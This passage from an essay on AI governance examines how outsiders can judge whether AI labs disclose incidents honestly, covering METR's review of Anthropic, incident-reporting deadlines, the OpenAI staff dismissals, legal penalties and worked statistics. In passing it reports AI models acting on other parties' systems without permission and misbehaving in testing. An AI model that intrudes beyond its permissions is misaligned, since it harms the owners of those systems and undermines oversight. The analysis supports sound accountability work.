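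Anthropic's arrangement with METR has already shown that an outsider with good access can add to what a lab tells the public. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close to 2 the estimate was and how uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

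Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review. This right was broader than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered set categories of information, perhaps because the work began on different terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in METR's companion report on the pace of research at Anthropic, the company refused to supply the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the committee that the material could help competitors, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator that could read the full text in confidence would partly solve this problem.

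Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people are socially close to the lab's, and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that these ties don't decide its findings, but one disagreement is weak evidence. The objection about access is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, but a bank can't end its examiners' access.

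Earlier reviews gave the lab more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, which is mildly to its credit, but a lab risks little by being generous with a reviewer who sees only what the lab has written.

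Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside auditors would have little to verify because the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is so young. In her view, the public would have to rely on the auditors' opaque judgment. This concern applies less to candor than to safety. Nobody has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is, but an auditor with the logs can establish when an employee first reported an incident and when the company told the victim.

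A lab that wanted to appear open to scrutiny without the risk could invite respected evaluators but give them only technical questions, or end the arrangement before anything goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce are temporary. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to this, but Anthropic can still withdraw it.

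### Deadlines that someone else audits

Deadlines make it harder for a lab to postpone bad news until it seems old, but only if the lab can't choose when the deadline period starts. Under OpenAI's framework of September 2026, its own staff assign cases to tracks. The company could therefore meet every deadline by putting awkward cases on the slowest track or by taking weeks to decide that something was an incident. OpenAI has not announced an outside audit of these decisions, and Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 did not follow such a published timetable.

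An auditor would need a complete log of the cases employees had flagged, with the time of each decision, including decisions to publish nothing. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If reviewers had wrongly withheld one in ten of the unpublished cases, an auditor who read 30 of them at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The audit would miss anything employees never logged, which is one reason to combine it with protection for staff.

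Legislators could make such reporting compulsory. A rule broader than California's or the EU's could cover any case in which a model acts on someone else's systems without permission, whether or not it causes harm. The rule could also assign some of the reporting to evaluators, as in Amodei's pledge. A compulsory report reveals less about a lab's character than a voluntary one, but breaking a clear rule would be stronger evidence against a lab than staying silent where no rule exists.

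Judging by the figures so far, a rule limited to outside systems probably wouldn't flood the regulator with reports, even though models misbehave constantly in testing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four intrusions, and OpenAI had published only 19 cases of all kinds by mid-October. The number of cases will grow as companies run more agents, so a regulator might want immediate reports of intrusions and a quarterly count of the rest.

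A second objection is that reports would expose security flaws, such as the one in the Australian Medicare website, before anyone had fixed them. This is a good reason to delay publishing the technical details, but not to delay telling the owner. A rule could require a confidential report to the owner and the regulator immediately, and a public one once the owner has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed, so that confidentiality doesn't become permanent.

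The most serious difficulty is that reporting duties may discourage labs from looking for incidents, because the duties usually begin only when a company learns of one. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring labs to do a minimum amount of searching and to publish how much they searched and what they left out. They could also lower penalties for incidents that labs find themselves, as the EPA does for environmental violations. An auditor could also hide staged incidents among a lab's records and count how many the lab's monitoring catches. This would measure how well the lab looks for incidents, which can't be judged from a list of its disclosures.

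### Staff protection and the dismissals at OpenAI

What happens to staff who report problems is better evidence than a written policy protecting them, because such a policy is easy to copy.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact there. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

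OpenAI said an investigation found that the fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

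In a letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". Korbak said the company had told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

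Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI might have a sound case that employment law or privacy keeps it from making, and a lab does need rules about confidential information. But a lab that was punishing awkward employees could issue the same statement, so the statement is almost no evidence either way. The researchers also have reason to present their conduct favorably. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which looks suspicious, but people on such an investigation handle unusually sensitive material and so have more chances to break the rules on it.

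Whoever is right, an employee who learned of a hidden incident the following week would have had more reason to keep quiet. Other employees can't see the evidence either, but they know that the person whose job was to talk to METR lost that job and says it was because of how he did it. An outsider should therefore be somewhat less confident that OpenAI protects its staff, but shouldn't conclude from this that the company retaliated.

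The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or to limit outside auditors. OpenAI did not end METR's work, since it included METR among the assessors it named in November. The rule about pre-approved employees does limit outside auditors to some extent, but there is no evidence that the dismissals led to it.

OpenAI's written policy also doesn't cover this case, because it gives no general protection for reports to independent researchers such as METR. Current and former OpenAI employees asked for broader protection in a 2024 open letter, which one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. The signatories urged labs not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half of them stayed anonymous.

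OpenAI could provide much better evidence by letting an independent reviewer examine the dismissals and publish a conclusion, even without the details. Extending its protection to conversations with evaluators would also help. Anthropic has told its staff they may speak freely to METR. That is a better rule, but outsiders have not yet seen what happens to an employee who uses it to embarrass the company.

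### Penalties for false statements

Legal penalties for lying make particular statements more believable, because a lab that lies in a signed report risks more than one that lies in a blog post. Cruise's false report to NHTSA led to a criminal charge, but its false statements to reporters did not. Boeing's settlement applied the same principle by requiring its two top executives to sign a certificate. Because these penalties apply to candid and deceitful labs alike, their existence doesn't help to tell the two apart.

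The size of the penalty matters too. Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal case, which a large lab would hardly notice. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't cover most of what a lab says about an ordinary intrusion.

Labs can avoid penalties for false statements by being vague or by declining to answer, as OpenAI did in August when members of Congress asked about similar incidents. Such penalties therefore work best alongside a duty to report and to correct errors, as in the British bill. Apollo needs formal confirmations before it can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. These confirmations could become useful evidence if senior executives signed them and the law punished false ones.

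### Counting the same evidence twice

Several of these signals tend to appear together. OpenAI published its reporting framework in September and named its assessors in November, both after the same series of incidents and under the same public pressure. An observer who counts them as two independent signs of candor will be overconfident.

In an invented example, 100 companies would be candid after an incident and 100 would not. Of the candid companies, 60 have a reporting framework and 60 have an outside assessor. Of the others, 30 have a framework and 30 have an assessor. Each signal alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. Companies that have one usually have the other.

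| Invented example | Candid companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 55 | 25 |
| Framework only | 5 | 5 |
| Assessor only | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 35 | 65 |

Of the 80 companies with both signals, 55 are candid, or 69 percent. The first signal alone raises the probability of candor from 50 to 67 percent, so the second adds only about two points. If the signals were independent, the second would double the odds again, to 4 to 1, and add 13 points for an 80 percent chance of candor. An outsider should therefore look for evidence with different origins, such as a lab's own disclosures and the findings of a regulator it did not choose.

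### How many incidents it would take

Even a good signal would take a long time to prove itself. Suppose that labs with a certain signal are candid after 80 percent of serious incidents and labs without it after 50 percent. By convention, a researcher wants no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level), and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of incidents needed in each group:

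*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 38.4

The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the chosen significance level and power. Rounding up gives 39 incidents in each group, or 78 in all. If the rates were 70 and 50 percent, each group would need 93 incidents, and if they were 90 and 30 percent, about ten.

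OpenAI's three main episodes, Anthropic's four intrusions and Meta's one make eight incidents in 2026. These eight reflect only six separate decisions about disclosure, because Anthropic disclosed three of its intrusions in a single post. At six a year, collecting 78 decisions would take 13 years, even if they were split evenly between labs with the signal and labs without it. Decisions by the same managers also resemble each other, so even more would be needed. Over that time, the labs might change leaders and come under different laws.

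An outsider can form a view of one lab before there are enough cases to establish that a signal works. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be candid about 80 percent of its incidents or about 50 percent. One candid disclosure raises the chance that it is the more candid kind from 50 to 62 percent. One concealment lowers that chance from 50 to 29 percent, because the more candid kind conceals incidents much less often. A single concealed incident should therefore change an observer's mind more than a single candid disclosure.

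### A forecast that events can check

A fairer test than looking back at 2026 would be to score the labs now, publish the scores with the reasons, and compare them with what the labs do next.

A panel could rate each lab on the five kinds of evidence and turn the ratings into a probability for each part of candor. A second panel that had not seen the forecasts would judge the outcomes. The evidence up to early December 2026 might support these starting estimates, based on judgment rather than a formula, of the probability that a lab will disclose its next serious incident before an outsider forces it to.

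| Lab | Chance of unprompted disclosure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 70% | It volunteered incidents that few others could have found, and METR now works inside the company |
| OpenAI | 50% | It kept quiet about the wiki but has since published many cases of its own |
| Google DeepMind | 40% | Google has an old record of silence about hidden faults, and there is no recent test |
| xAI | 40% | There is almost no evidence about hidden faults |
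| Meta | 30% | It confirmed its 2026 breach only after a leak |

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. If Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their next incident unprompted and Meta did not, the forecasts for those three would score (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Giving every lab 50 percent would score 0.25. If the detailed forecasts couldn't beat that rule over many incidents, the five kinds of evidence would be weak predictors.

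The panel could collect results faster by also scoring companies in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where outside inspection and staff protection vary too. It would have to revisit old scores whenever a hidden incident came to light, since a year with a successfully concealed incident looks at first like a year without one. Labs might adopt the listed practices only to improve their scores. That would spoil a signal such as an ethics statement, but it would do less damage here, because an investigator with real access makes concealment harder whatever the lab's reason for granting it.
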